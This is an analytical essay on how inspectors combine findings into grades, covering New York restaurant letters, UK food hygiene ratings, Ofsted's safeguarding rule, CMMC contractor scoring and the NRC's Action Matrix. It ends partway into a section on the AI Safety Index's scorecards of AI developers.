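A doctor who doubts a trial's overall grade can look up the judgement on each domain, but someone choosing a place for lunch will rarely check that kind of detail, so public inspectors have relied heavily on single grades. New York City adds up points to grade its restaurants. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give a school the lowest overall grade for one serious failure to keep children safe. Food inspectors in the UK also add up points, but the worst score limits the overall grade.

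### How New York grades a restaurant

New York's health department has scored restaurant inspections in points since 2003 and converted the points into letter grades since July 2010. Inspectors give each violation between 2 and 28 points, depending on its type and severity, according to Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). They add up the points, and a lower total is better. Under the 2005 rules, two hot dishes kept below 140°F added 8 points and three added 9. Thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area added 6 points, and thirty-one added 7.

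| Points | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | A |
| 14 to 27 | B |
| 28 or more | C |

lettergrades.nyc, an unofficial site, still lists the same cut-offs.

Like any weighted sum, this score lets the absence of other faults make up for a serious one. A restaurant with three hot dishes at an unsafe temperature and no other faults has 9 points and gets an A, while one with seven minor faults at 2 points each, such as a toilet without a waste bin, has 14 points and doesn't. But a single violation can also lead to a bad result. If a restaurant doesn't correct a public health hazard before the inspection ends, the inspector adds 28 points, which is enough for a C. The department can also close a restaurant over a hazard that nobody can correct immediately, according to the NYC Health Department's *Food Service Establishments*.

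A restaurant with fewer than 14 points gets an A at once. Any other restaurant gets a second, unannounced inspection, typically within a month, and that score sets the letter, so a restaurant with 20 points on the first visit can still get an A, a B or a C. According to the NYC Health Department, an owner whose restaurant gets a B or C can post a "grade pending" card until a tribunal has had a chance to hear the case. Ho found that most owners did so.

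The second visit gives restaurants another chance at an A, even if they haven't improved. In the first year, 39% of restaurants got an A on the first visit. Of those with 14 to 27 points, 38% got an A on the second, which the department presented as improvement. Ho replies that the process could be entirely random, with a two-fifths chance of an A on any visit. In that case, the share of restaurants with an A after two visits would be

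$$1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%,$$

which is not far from the 69% that the department reported.

The department is stricter when it schedules inspections, because the worse of the two scores determines how soon the next round begins. A restaurant that gets 30 points and then 10 has an A in its window, but under the 2010 rules inspectors start again within about five months instead of a year.

### Scores that stop at 13

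Ho examined 126,938 scored inspections of 23,153 restaurants, using data published in December 2011. Before letter grades, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14. Among inspections with one of these two scores, the share at 13 rose from 44% to 73%.

The one-point difference also affects what owners pay, because a restaurant with an A pays no food safety fines, according to Food Safety News (2013). Ho accepts that owners may have cleaned up just enough to get the better letter. But an owner can't easily aim for exactly 13, because nobody knows what the inspector will notice. Average scores also got worse over the period, which doesn't suggest a general improvement. It seems more likely that many inspectors avoided giving a fourteenth point. Some of the 13s may also come from the tribunal, since the department appears to replace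 the original score when a hearing reduces it. The published data can't show how many of the 13s each explanation accounts for.

This pressure is harder to detect than pressure to downgrade a material weakness in financial controls, because an inspector who wants to spare a restaurant with 14 points can take a point off almost any violation. For example, the inspector can count 30 mouse droppings instead of 31.

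The total also depends on how the score sheet divides the faults. New York has separate violations for rats, mice, roaches and flies, each worth at least 5 points, so a restaurant with slight evidence of any three loses its A. San Diego, which also grades restaurants by letter, has a single violation for rodents, insects and other animals, worth 2 or 4 points.

### Two visits to the same kitchen

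To test how informative a restaurant's score is, Ho compared the first inspections in two successive rounds at 14,552 New York restaurants. The earlier score explained less than 2% of the variation in the later one, compared with roughly 25% in San Diego.

| First score in the range for | Chance of a score in the A range next time |
|---|---|
| A | 37% |
| B | 27% |
| C | 20% |

Per Se, a restaurant with three Michelin stars, got 23 points, then 8 on its reinspection, then 41 at the start of the next round. A falafel shop in Greenwich Village went from 59 points to 5.

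Some of this variation is probably real. Months pass between rounds, and owners with a bad score have good reason to clean up. Ho therefore looked separately at restaurants that scored in the A range both times, and again found no meaningful correlation. But that check is fairly weak, because a correlation is hard to detect when all the scores fall between 0 and 13.

The city comptroller's 2009 audit shows more directly that inspectors differed. It covered 67 inspectors who had each done more than 100 inspections in a year, supposedly at randomly assigned restaurants. The average score was 25 points, but some inspectors averaged 15 and others 50. Restaurant inspectors seem to disagree at least as much as the reviewers who grade clinical trials, although adding up many items should have cancelled some of their errors.

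Ho suspects that New York's score sheet makes its scores less consistent than San Diego's. It has 68 scored violations to San Diego's 48, and for most of them the inspector can choose from a wider range of points relative to the cut-off for an A. Los Angeles uses a sheet similar to San Diego's and gets similarly consistent scores. The explanation is plausible, but Ho didn't test it, and the comptroller had also criticised New York's supervision of its inspectors. San Diego's scores are more repeatable, but nearly every restaurant there gets an A, so the letters barely help a diner choose.

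The NYC Food Policy Center's *Understanding NYC’s Restaurant Grading System* reports that 22,136 of the 26,902 restaurants subject to inspection in 2018, or about 82%, had an A at the end of that year. The city closed 1,495 restaurants during the year for unsanitary conditions.

### Whether the letters prevent illness

The best-known evidence for restaurant grades comes from Los Angeles. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the area with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This result influenced many later policies. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* re-examines the result with more than five times as much hospital data, covering 1983 to 2009, and casts doubt on it.

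In New York, Ho found no fall in restaurant complaints to the city's telephone line after letter grading began. Google searches for "food poisoning" didn't fall either, compared with nearby areas that had no grades. Both measures are indirect, and the grades may have made people more aware of hygiene and so more likely to complain, which could hide a real improvement. Ho didn't use hospital data, but fewer than 0.3% of Americans with food poisoning go to hospital anyway. An effect as large as the one claimed for Los Angeles should probably have shown up, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

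*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* is more favourable, finding that New York's policy improved inspection scores and reduced fines, with little clear effect on restaurants' sales. However, better scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens if inspectors have become more reluctant to score restaurants above 13. Researchers also disagree about whether restaurants with bad scores make more people ill, and if scores don't predict illness, a better way of adding up the points won't help.

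The letter grades also led inspectors to spend less of their time on the worst restaurants and more on deciding between an A and a B. Before 2010, between 8% and 15% of inspections were follow-up visits to restaurants that had failed with 28 points or more, but afterwards fewer than 5% were. The new reinspections took up much more time, and 58% of them went to restaurants that had first scored in the B range. The city also planned to hire 20 more inspectors, which may have made up for some of the change, and worse restaurants now start their next round of inspections sooner.

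### The cap in UK food hygiene ratings

The UK's Food Hygiene Rating Scheme adds up scores but limits how much a good area can offset a bad one. Local councils inspect food businesses and rate them from 5 (very good) to 0 (urgent improvement necessary), following the Food Standards Agency's national guidance, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2023).

Inspectors score a food business in three areas, and higher scores are worse. According to Dover District Council's *How your Rating is Calculated*, food handling and the condition of the building can each score from 0 to 25 in steps of 5, and the management and documentation of food safety can score 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30. The business gets the rating that matches its total only if no single score is too high, as in this table from Derby City Council (2018).

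| Total score | Highest score allowed in any area | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 to 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 35 to 40 | 15 | 2 |
| 45 to 50 | 20 | 1 |
| More than 50 | No limit | 0 |

Suppose two cafés each have a total of 20. The first scores 10 for food handling, 10 for its building and 0 for management, so it gets a 4. The second scores 0 for food handling on the day and 0 for its building, but 20 for management because it has almost no system for keeping food safe. Its total would also earn a 4, but a café with any score above 10 can't get a 4 or a 3, and one with any score above 15 can't get a 2. The second café therefore gets a 1.

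| Handling | Building | Management | Total | Rating from the total alone | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

In an example from Blackpool Council, similar to the third row, a business with a total of 30 gets a 2 instead of a 3 because one of its scores is 15.

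The cap lowers the rating in 112 of the 180 possible combinations of the three scores, although real businesses aren't spread evenly across those combinations. The total also affects the rating. A business with one score of 10 and two zeros gets a 4, while one with three 10s gets a 3. The rating therefore reflects both the worst area and problems spread across all three, and neither a plain sum nor a worst-finding rule does both well.

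A cap makes some of the inspector's decisions matter more. Management can't score 15, so an inspector who thinks the records are worse than a 10 has to choose 20, which lowers the best possible rating from 4 to 1. Businesses can appeal, and they seem most likely to do so over this step.

### One failure that decided a school's grade

Until September 2024, Ofsted gave each state school it fully inspected one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. It also graded separate areas, such as the quality of education and pupils' behaviour. Ofsted normally graded the whole school inadequate if its safeguarding, the arrangements that protect children from harm, was ineffective. All Saints Fordham's *Ofsted 2022*, a message to parents about the school's own inadequate grade, explains this rule.

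The obvious justification for the rule is that excellent mathematics lessons don't protect a child from an abusive adult. But besides warning parents, the grade could lead to a council-run school becoming an academy (a state school run by a trust) and to staff losing their jobs.

### Caversham Primary School

Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading on 15 and 16 November 2022. It had rated the school outstanding in 2009 and had not inspected it since, because outstanding schools were exempt from the usual timetable until 2021. The inspectors judged the school inadequate on safeguarding grounds only (House of Commons Library, 2024). The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life on 8 January 2023, before Ofsted had published its report.

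In *Ruth Perry* (2023), the coroner Heidi Connor concluded that the inspection contributed to Perry's death. She considered the result one cause of Perry's distress, but not the only one. She found that parts of the inspection had lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity. She was also concerned about the long wait for the report and about the confidentiality rules, which had left Perry feeling unable to discuss the likely result in any detail, even when she sought mental health support. Connor asked readers to focus on the system, policies and training rather than on any individual inspector.

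The evidence about safeguarding was mixed. The lead inspector had told the chair of governors that the school had a robust safeguarding culture and that all children felt safe. Inspectors gave different estimates of how long the problems would take to fix, up to 30 working days (six weeks). The report came out on 21 March 2023, about 18 weeks after the inspection. Inspectors returned on 21 June and rated the school good in every area (Ofsted, *Caversham Primary School*). Perry's sister, Julia Waters, credited the staff and the steps Perry had already taken (Reading Today, 2023).

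Connor described two imaginary schools. School A is good in every area but has safeguarding problems that it can fix quickly, and school B is "dreadful in all respects". Both would be graded inadequate and, if councils ran them, would face the same possible consequences.

Her example raises two problems. The first is that one label covers very different schools, which will happen under any worst-finding rule. Ofsted already published grades for the separate areas, so a careful reader could tell A from B, but both schools got the same headline grade and faced the same threat of conversion. The second is the delay. If school A fixes its problems in six weeks and the report appears in week 18, parents get a warning about faults that no longer exist. A faster report or a check just before publication would solve this without changing how Ofsted combines its findings.

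### Serious faults with quick repairs

A fault can be serious even if it is easy to fix. Suppose a school has never checked the criminal record of a new caretaker. The check may take only days, but until someone does it, nobody knows whether the children are safe around him. The severity of the finding should reflect that danger. The time needed to fix the fault is more relevant to what happens next, such as whether the school needs new managers.

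A quick repair may also leave the cause in place. If the school skipped the caretaker's check because nobody is responsible for checks, it will probably skip the next one too. Inspectors therefore need to look at how the school now hires people as well as the caretaker's file.

Ofsted has made several changes to how it handles such cases. Its reply to the coroner, *Prevention of Future Deaths Report (Regulation 28)* (2024), describes the first ones.

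- **During the inspection:** since September 2023, Ofsted's handbooks have said that a school can correct minor administrative errors while the inspectors are still there, before they reach a judgement.
- **After the report:** also since September 2023, inspectors have returned within three months to schools that were inadequate only because of safeguarding. The first school to get such a visit, in November 2023, went up to good.
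- **Before the report:** in September 2024, Ofsted (2024) announced that schools with safeguarding issues and no other concerns could fix them before it published the report.

The last change lets inspectors suspend an inspection, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. They must first find that the school would be good or outstanding in every area if its safeguarding were effective. They then judge whether its leaders can solve the problem within three months. If so, they suspend the inspection and return to finish it within that time. Meanwhile, Ofsted doesn't publish the report, but parents get a letter.

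This is better than publishing a grade that may be out of date within weeks, and inspectors still check the repair. Deadlines for correction are also common in defence contracting. But parents wait up to three months for the full report on a problem that could affect their children now, so they depend on the letter being frank.

The suspension also brings back a little compensation. Two schools could have the same safeguarding fault and be equally able to fix it, but only the one with good teaching gets extra time. Ofsted could reasonably argue that a school with good results elsewhere probably has capable leaders, but inspectors judge leaders' capacity anyway, so they could apply the same test to both schools.

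Ofsted also tried to make the decisive judgement more consistent. Since April 2023, inspectors have had to call a national duty desk whenever their evidence might lead them to judge safeguarding ineffective. In the autumn term of 2023, inspectors called the desk about 269 schools and judged safeguarding ineffective at 17 of them. Ofsted points out that the other 252 would not all have failed without the desk, so the figures don't show how many judgements the calls changed. Still, a second opinion makes sense when one judgement settles the whole grade, and getting one on that judgement alone takes much less work than getting one on every area.

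### What replaced the single grade

On 2 September 2024, the government ended overall grades for state schools with immediate effect. Parents would instead see four grades, for quality of education, behaviour and attitudes, personal development, and leadership and management, according to the ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2024). The House of Commons Library's *Ofsted* (2024) explains that inspectors also stated whether safeguarding was effective.

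After this change, parents no longer saw a one-word grade for the whole school, but a single failure could still lead to intervention under the worst-finding rule. Tes' *Schools must not use Ofsted logos for this year’s judgements* reports that one inadequate grade, or ineffective safeguarding, still put a school in a formal "category of concern". Inspectors then decided whether it had serious weaknesses or needed special measures.

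The government did soften another, count-based rule, which had let it change a school's management after two "requires improvement" judgements. The Department for Education (2024) said it would now prefer to offer such schools help from a stronger school, except where a change of management was already due that term.

Ofsted introduced report cards in autumn 2025. They grade each area on a five-point scale: exceptional, strong standard, expected standard, needs attention and urgent improvement. Safeguarding has its own entry. Ofsted's *Berrywood Primary School* (2025), an early report card dated 18 November, records that the school met the safeguarding standards. Ofsted carries out monitoring inspections at schools with any area in the bottom two grades.

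### For and against a single grade

Supporters of single grades argue that people have little time and will ignore anything complicated. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reviewed many kinds of public disclosure and rated only two "highly effective". Restaurant hygiene grades were one of them, because they are simple and easy to understand. There is some evidence that people use the grades. In a survey of 502 New Yorkers, about six in ten had seen the letter grades and considered them at least some of the time when choosing where to eat, though this doesn't show that the grades led them to safer restaurants.

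Without an overall grade, people still combine the results themselves. A parent comparing five schools on four grades each has 20 results to consider. Some parents will average them, others will look only at behaviour, and a local newspaper may publish a ranking with its own weights. An official rule is at least open to criticism. Regulators also need a rule to decide whether to intervene in a school.

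The government argued that the single grade didn't give a "fair and accurate" picture and that only a minority of parents and teachers supported it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Single headline Ofsted grades to be scrapped with “immediate effect”*. Connor added that Ofsted had not weighed the benefit of a simple message against its effect on teachers' welfare. A single grade also makes small differences matter more than they should, as the scores of 13 in New York suggest.

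For schools, reporting safeguarding separately seems a clear improvement. Parents can see both that a school has failed to protect children properly and that its teaching is good, whereas the headline under the old rule showed only the failure. One bad result can still bring inspectors back, though, so the stakes for headteachers have fallen less than the new format suggests.

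## Defence contractors and nuclear plants, where severity and counts are combined

The UK's food hygiene scheme adds up scores and caps the rating according to the worst one. Two American regulators also combine severity with number, in nearly opposite ways. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, scores its contractors' cybersecurity in points but won't pass a contractor that fails to meet an important requirement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each finding at a nuclear plant a colour to show its severity, and increases oversight when less serious findings accumulate.

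### How a defence contractor loses points

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether companies that work for the Defense Department protect its information. Level 2, the middle of three levels, is for companies that hold "controlled unclassified information", such as engineering drawings that are sensitive but not secret. These companies must meet 110 security requirements in 14 families, according to *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the department's chief information officer. The requirements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

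A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each unmet requirement. The *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the deductions.

| Points lost | Likely effect of the gap | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of the data | 42 | Protecting systems when staff leave or change jobs |
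| 3 | A specific and confined effect on security | 14 | Giving users only the access their work needs |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 | Locking a screen after a period of inactivity |

For two more requirements, an assessor deducts three or five points, depending on how much of the safeguard is missing. The last requirement, a written plan describing the company's systems and their security, has no points because an assessor can't complete the assessment without it. A contractor that had the plan but met none of the other requirements would score −203.

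Each requirement has a fixed point value, so assessors don't judge how severe a particular shortfall is. This avoids the arguments managers and auditors have over whether to call a weakness in financial controls material, but it is crude. A contractor that forgot to close one former employee's account could lose the same five points as one that has never closed any. Most requirements have several parts, and failing one part means failing the whole requirement, so a worst-finding rule applies within each of them.

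Disputes are therefore more likely to be about whether a requirement is met. Assessors must count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" if the contractor has a suitable plan to fix it and is making progress. They must also accept a lasting exception described in the contractor's security plan. A requirement that the contractor has never implemented remains unmet, even if the plan for it is good. A contractor with a broken safeguard has good reason to present the fault as temporary, since five points and the whole result may depend on how the fault is classified.

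### Two contractors with 105 points

A contractor that meets every requirement gets "final" Level 2 status. One that falls short can get "conditional" status, but only if it satisfies three conditions set out in the eCFR:

- Its score is at least 80% of the maximum, which is 88 points.
- No open requirement costs more than one point. The only exception is encryption that the contractor uses but that lacks the required federal validation, which costs three.
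- It meets six named requirements, whatever they cost. They cover the security plan, connections to outside systems, information on public websites, escorts for visitors, records of who enters the building, and control of keys and other means of entry.

Suppose contractor A has five one-point gaps. Its screens don't lock, its computers' clocks aren't synchronized, it shows no privacy notice at login, it doesn't limit failed logins, and it lets staff reuse old passwords. Contractor B has one gap, which is that it doesn't close accounts when people leave. Both score 105, but only A gets conditional status, because B's gap is worth five points.

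| Contractor | Open requirements | Score | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five at 1 point | 105 | Yes |
| B | One at 5 points | 105 | No |
| C | Twenty-two at 1 point, none of them on the barred list | 88 | Yes |
| D | Escorts for visitors, at 1 point | 109 | No |

Contractor D has the best score in the table but fails. Comparing Level 2 with Level 1, the basic level for companies with less sensitive information, explains why. Level 1 allows no open requirements, and a contractor with Level 2 status automatically satisfies it. The Level 1 requirements correspond to 17 of the 110 at Level 2. Twelve of these are worth three or five points, so the limit on points already keeps them from staying open. The other five are worth one point each and are all on the barred list. Without the list, a contractor could get Level 2 status while failing Level 1.

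The weights affect conditional status less than you would expect from the scoring table. Any five-point gap rules it out, as does any three-point gap outside the encryption exception. The minimum score therefore mainly limits the number of one-point gaps to 22, or to 19 if the contractor also uses the exception. Raising the five-point weight to ten would not change any decision about conditional status.

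A limit of 22 is generous, because only 46 requirements, each worth one point, may stay open at all. The rules also don't deduct extra points when gaps make each other worse. A contractor might have no alarm for when its logging system stops, fail to protect the logs from alteration, and let too many administrators switch logging off. An intruder with an administrator's account could then work unseen and erase the traces. The contractor would lose three points in total, score 107 and still qualify.

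Level 3, for contractors that need stronger protection, adds 24 requirements and weights them equally, at one point each. For conditional status, a contractor must meet at least 20 of them, including seven that are mandatory. The contractor must also have met every Level 2 requirement before the Level 3 assessment starts.

### 180 days to close the rest

Conditional status lasts up to 180 days, and a contractor can win a contract during that time, according to the department's acquisition rule in the Federal Register. By the end, the contractor must have closed every gap and had an assessor confirm it. For a company that needs outside certification, the assessor must come from an accredited firm, and this second assessment covers only the gaps found in the first.

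If the contractor misses the deadline, its status expires. It can't win new contracts that require Level 2 for that system until it earns a new status, and the department can apply the usual contractual remedies to existing contracts. The points therefore determine only whether the contractor gets more time. After 180 days, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, because final status requires the contractor to meet all 110 requirements.

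This is a good way to use compensation. Almost any company will have a few small faults on the day of an assessment, and refusing work to every such company would be excessive. But the department bears some risk, because a contractor with 22 open gaps may handle the department's drawings for half a year.

Contractor B's result may also change. During the assessment and for ten business days afterwards, an assessor may reconsider an unmet requirement if the final report hasn't gone out, new evidence shows that the contractor meets the requirement, and the change doesn't weaken anything else. This plainly helps a company that couldn't find a document in time, but the wording is less clear about whether it helps one that closed the stale accounts that week.

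Final status then lasts three years, counted from the date of the conditional status if there was one. A senior official at the company has to affirm every year that it still complies. The full assessment does not have to be repeated during those three years, so the affirmation matters a lot for a company whose systems change often.

### The suspension of outside assessments

Since July 2026, the department has mostly left contractors to apply these rules to themselves. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) described the assessments as a way for the department to verify that contractors had implemented the standards, and planned to phase in the requirements over three years. Self-assessments began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become more widely used on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal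 of Freedom* (2026) suspended that phase on 13 July. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a September memo told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements.

Cost was the main reason for the pause. Suppliers had complained of bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an assessor, and some were reconsidering defence work (Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. By this rough comparison, about two thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. The two groups of companies may differ, but the figures suggest that much of the cost comes from the requirements themselves, which still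 apply.

Small contractors have asked for a narrower scope as well as lower costs. At a congressional hearing in November 2026, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay an assessor and make any repairs. He and other witnesses blamed unclear marking of sensitive information, which leads companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs it (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). Lattie didn't want the department to lower its standards. Better marking would reduce the cost without changing how the scheme combines findings.

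Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, had a different criticism: an assessment only checks security at one point in time, and compliance doesn't equal security. She also said the scheme didn't address how to make a manufacturing line resilient. The scoping rules support that second point. Factory machinery that can handle sensitive data but can't be fully secured counts as a "specialized asset". At Level 2, assessors review how the security plan deals with this equipment but don't test it against the other requirements. A contractor could therefore score 110 with a poorly protected production line, and changing the point values wouldn't expose the weakness.

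Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, disagrees. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), she says she thinks this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. By late October, the task force reviewing the scheme had outlined some short- and medium-term steps to address its long-running problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

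The suspension may weaken the rule against serious gaps, which now depends largely on contractors reporting their own gaps honestly. In November 2026, two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle Justice Department claims that they had lacked security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024, omitted required safeguards and submitted inaccurate assessments (Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026)). These are allegations, and one case can't show how common the problem is. Still, companies have an incentive to conceal a five-point gap, because admitting it immediately rules them out of a contract, while a penalty for concealing it may come years later or never.

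Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department says it will still enforce the standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". The government's result overrides the contractor's own. How well this deters false scores will depend on how many contractors the government assesses.

Outside assessors may not be consistent either. The Cyber AB, the body that accredits them, told the department's review that it supported reducing "inconsistent conformity interpretations". It is well placed to know about such inconsistency, but it gave no measure of how often two assessors would disagree about the same contractor. Such disagreement matters because one disputed requirement can decide the result. Rare errors also add up, as they do across the domains of a clinical trial. If each of the 42 five-point requirements carried an independent 1%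 chance of error, a fully compliant contractor would have a 34% chance of a false failure.

### How the NRC colours a finding

The NRC has used its Reactor Oversight Process for American nuclear power plants since 2000, when it replaced periodic ratings that critics considered too subjective. The NRC now uses its inspectors' findings and performance indicators that the plants report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Each finding or indicator gets one of four colours, from green through white and yellow to red.

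For many findings about reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a backup diesel generator has a fault that would have made it fail in an emergency, and that such a fault would add 24 in a million to the annual chance of core damage if it lasted all year. If the fault lasted two months, the increase for the year is 4 in a million and the finding is white. If it lasted two weeks, the increase is about 0.9 in a million and the finding is green. The colour may therefore depend on when the generator broke, which the plant and the inspectors may not know exactly. The NRC lets the plant present its own analysis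 before settling on white or a worse colour.

Calculating colours from risk gives the NRC a firmer basis for severity than most auditors have, because white findings about a pump and a valve represent a similar range of risk. But the NRC can't calculate every colour this way. For security guards or emergency drills, it relies on decision charts and judgement, so white findings are harder to compare across areas.

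### One plant in the Action Matrix

The NRC sorts the inputs into seven "cornerstones" of safety in three areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and security. A table called the Action Matrix then converts the colours into a level of response. In early 2025, the matrix had five columns.

| Column | Inputs that put a plant there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white inputs in an area | An extra inspection of the causes and repairs |
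| 3 | Three white inputs in an area, or one yellow input | A broader extra inspection, including whether similar faults exist elsewhere |
| 4 | One red input, several yellow inputs, or cornerstones that are degraded repeatedly or in greater number | A wide-ranging inspection of the whole plant and closer involvement of senior NRC officials |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

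A cornerstone is degraded if it has one yellow input or three white ones.

A hypothetical plant starts the year with only green inputs. In the first quarter, it has too many unplanned shutdowns, so the indicator turns white and the plant moves to column 2. In the second quarter, inspectors find the faulty generator, which adds a second white input, but the plant stays in column 2. In the third quarter, they find that staff couldn't reliably classify an emergency, which adds a third white input. All three inputs belong to reactor safety, so the plant moves to column 3, although none of them would have put it there alone.

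In the fourth quarter, inspectors discover gaps in the plant's flood barriers and rate the finding yellow. The plant is already in column 3 of the matrix, so it stays there. A second yellow finding would move it to column 4. If the gaps had been serious enough for a red finding in the first quarter, the plant would have gone straight from column 1 to column 4.

Plants have reached column 4 by both routes. Browns Ferry in Alabama got there in 2011 because of one red finding about a failed valve. Pilgrim in Massachusetts got there in 2015 by accumulating white inputs, with no yellow or red ones.

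Green findings don't move a plant to a higher column of the matrix, however many there are. GAO reported in 2006 that about 97% of more than 4,000 findings since 2001 had been green, so only about 3% could affect a plant's column. If many green findings share a cause, such as staff not following procedures, the NRC can raise the pattern with the plant as a "cross-cutting issue", but this doesn't in itself move the plant to another column.

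### From two white inputs to three

Until 2015, two white inputs in the same cornerstone were enough to put a plant in column 3. The Commission then raised the number to three. NRC staff had argued that two white inputs indicated a smaller problem than one yellow input, although both led to the same large inspection.

The risk figures give some support to this view. The midpoint of the white range on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2 in a million. Two findings at that level add up to about 6.3 in a million, and three add up to about 9.5, just short of the yellow threshold of 10.

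However, the sum is a fair guide only if the faults are unrelated. If a broken pump was the plant's last defence against a generator failure, the two faults together could be far more dangerous than the sum suggests. Two white inputs in one cornerstone may also share a cause, such as poor maintenance, which the broader inspection is meant to uncover. Waiting for a third finding delays that inspection. Some plants that would have been in column 3 before the change are now in column 2, so the industry's record looks better even though the change made no plant safer.

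I find the staff's argument reasonable for unrelated findings. For related ones, it would be better to assess the faults together and base the colour on their combined risk, which might turn two white findings into one yellow.

### How long a finding counts

For most of the process's history, an inspection finding rated white or worse counted in the matrix for at least four quarters, even if the plant repaired the fault within days. It counted for longer if an extra inspection showed that the plant hadn't understood or corrected the cause. In 2019, NRC staff proposed dropping the four-quarter minimum and no longer counting a finding once the plant had passed the extra inspection.

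How long each finding stays open affects how findings combine. Suppose a plant has white findings in January, June and November, all in reactor safety. If each stays open for a year, all three are open in November and the plant moves to column 3. If each closes after four months, the same three findings never overlap and the plant stays in column 2. Closing findings promptly rewards quick repairs, but it could also hide the fact that a plant keeps having new problems.

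The defence scheme, by contrast, does not carry earlier findings forward. A contractor that closes 22 gaps on day 179 gets the same final status as one that had none, and the assessment three years later starts again from 110 points. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier is safe to use now, but a supervisor responsible for the same plant for decades has more reason to care how often things go wrong.

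### Consistency and blind spots at the NRC

In 2013, GAO found that NRC inspection results differed widely between regions. From 2000 to 2012, the western region recorded more than 2.5 times as many low-level violations per reactor as the southeastern one. The regions differed less on more serious violations, which get more review from outside the region. The NRC had not established why the low-level figures varied. Western plants may have been worse, but it seems at least as likely that inspectors differed in what they thought worth recording.

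On this evidence, a scheme that counted every finding would have made southeastern plants look much safer. The matrix largely avoids this problem by ignoring green findings, but this makes the line between green and white very important. A plant gets no extra inspection for ten green findings but may get one for a single white finding.

No method of combining colours can account for a fault that inspectors miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer, and the inputs to its grade had been green. The red finding was accurate, but it came only after workers had discovered the hole.

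The process may soon change considerably. Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise it to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks, with final rules and guidance due by November 2026. The matrix above predates any changes under the order. Fewer inspections would probably mean fewer white findings, and plants would then move to column 1 whether or not they had become safer. Anyone comparing plants before and after a revision would need to know how many hours inspectors spent at each plant in both periods.

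### Refusing a pass or adding oversight

The two designs lead to different results for the invented AI developers A and B. A had one critical finding and B had eight moderate ones. If a developer loses five points for a critical finding and one for a moderate finding, A scores 105 and B scores 102. Under the defence rules, A gets no status despite its higher score, while B gets conditional status and 180 days to close its findings.

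If critical findings count as red and moderate ones as white, A goes in column 4 of the NRC's matrix. B goes in column 3 if at least three of its findings fall within one area. Both developers get extra attention, A more than B. If moderate findings count as green instead, B stays in column 1 and gets no extra inspection. Using the NRC's design therefore requires justifying how severe findings must be before they add up, whereas the defence rules require justifying which findings may stay open.

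The difference partly reflects what each regulator can do. A contracting officer has to decide whether a company may have the contract, so the department needs a pass or fail result and a deadline. The NRC rarely wants to shut a plant over a white finding and can send more inspectors instead, which also gives it more information for the next grade. A contractor that fails its assessment goes without the contract, and the department may learn nothing more about the company's security until it applies again.

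## Published scorecards of AI developers regraded by their worst result

The groups that publish grades for AI developers mostly can't go in and run their own tests, as nuclear inspectors can at a plant, so they rely on what the companies disclose. Nearly all of them combine their results by averaging, adding up points or counting. Regrading a company by its worst result often changes its grade a lot.

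### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The fourth edition (Summer 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before its release |
| Current Harms | 9 | How well the company's main model does on safety benchmarks |
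| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether the company sets measurable thresholds for risk |
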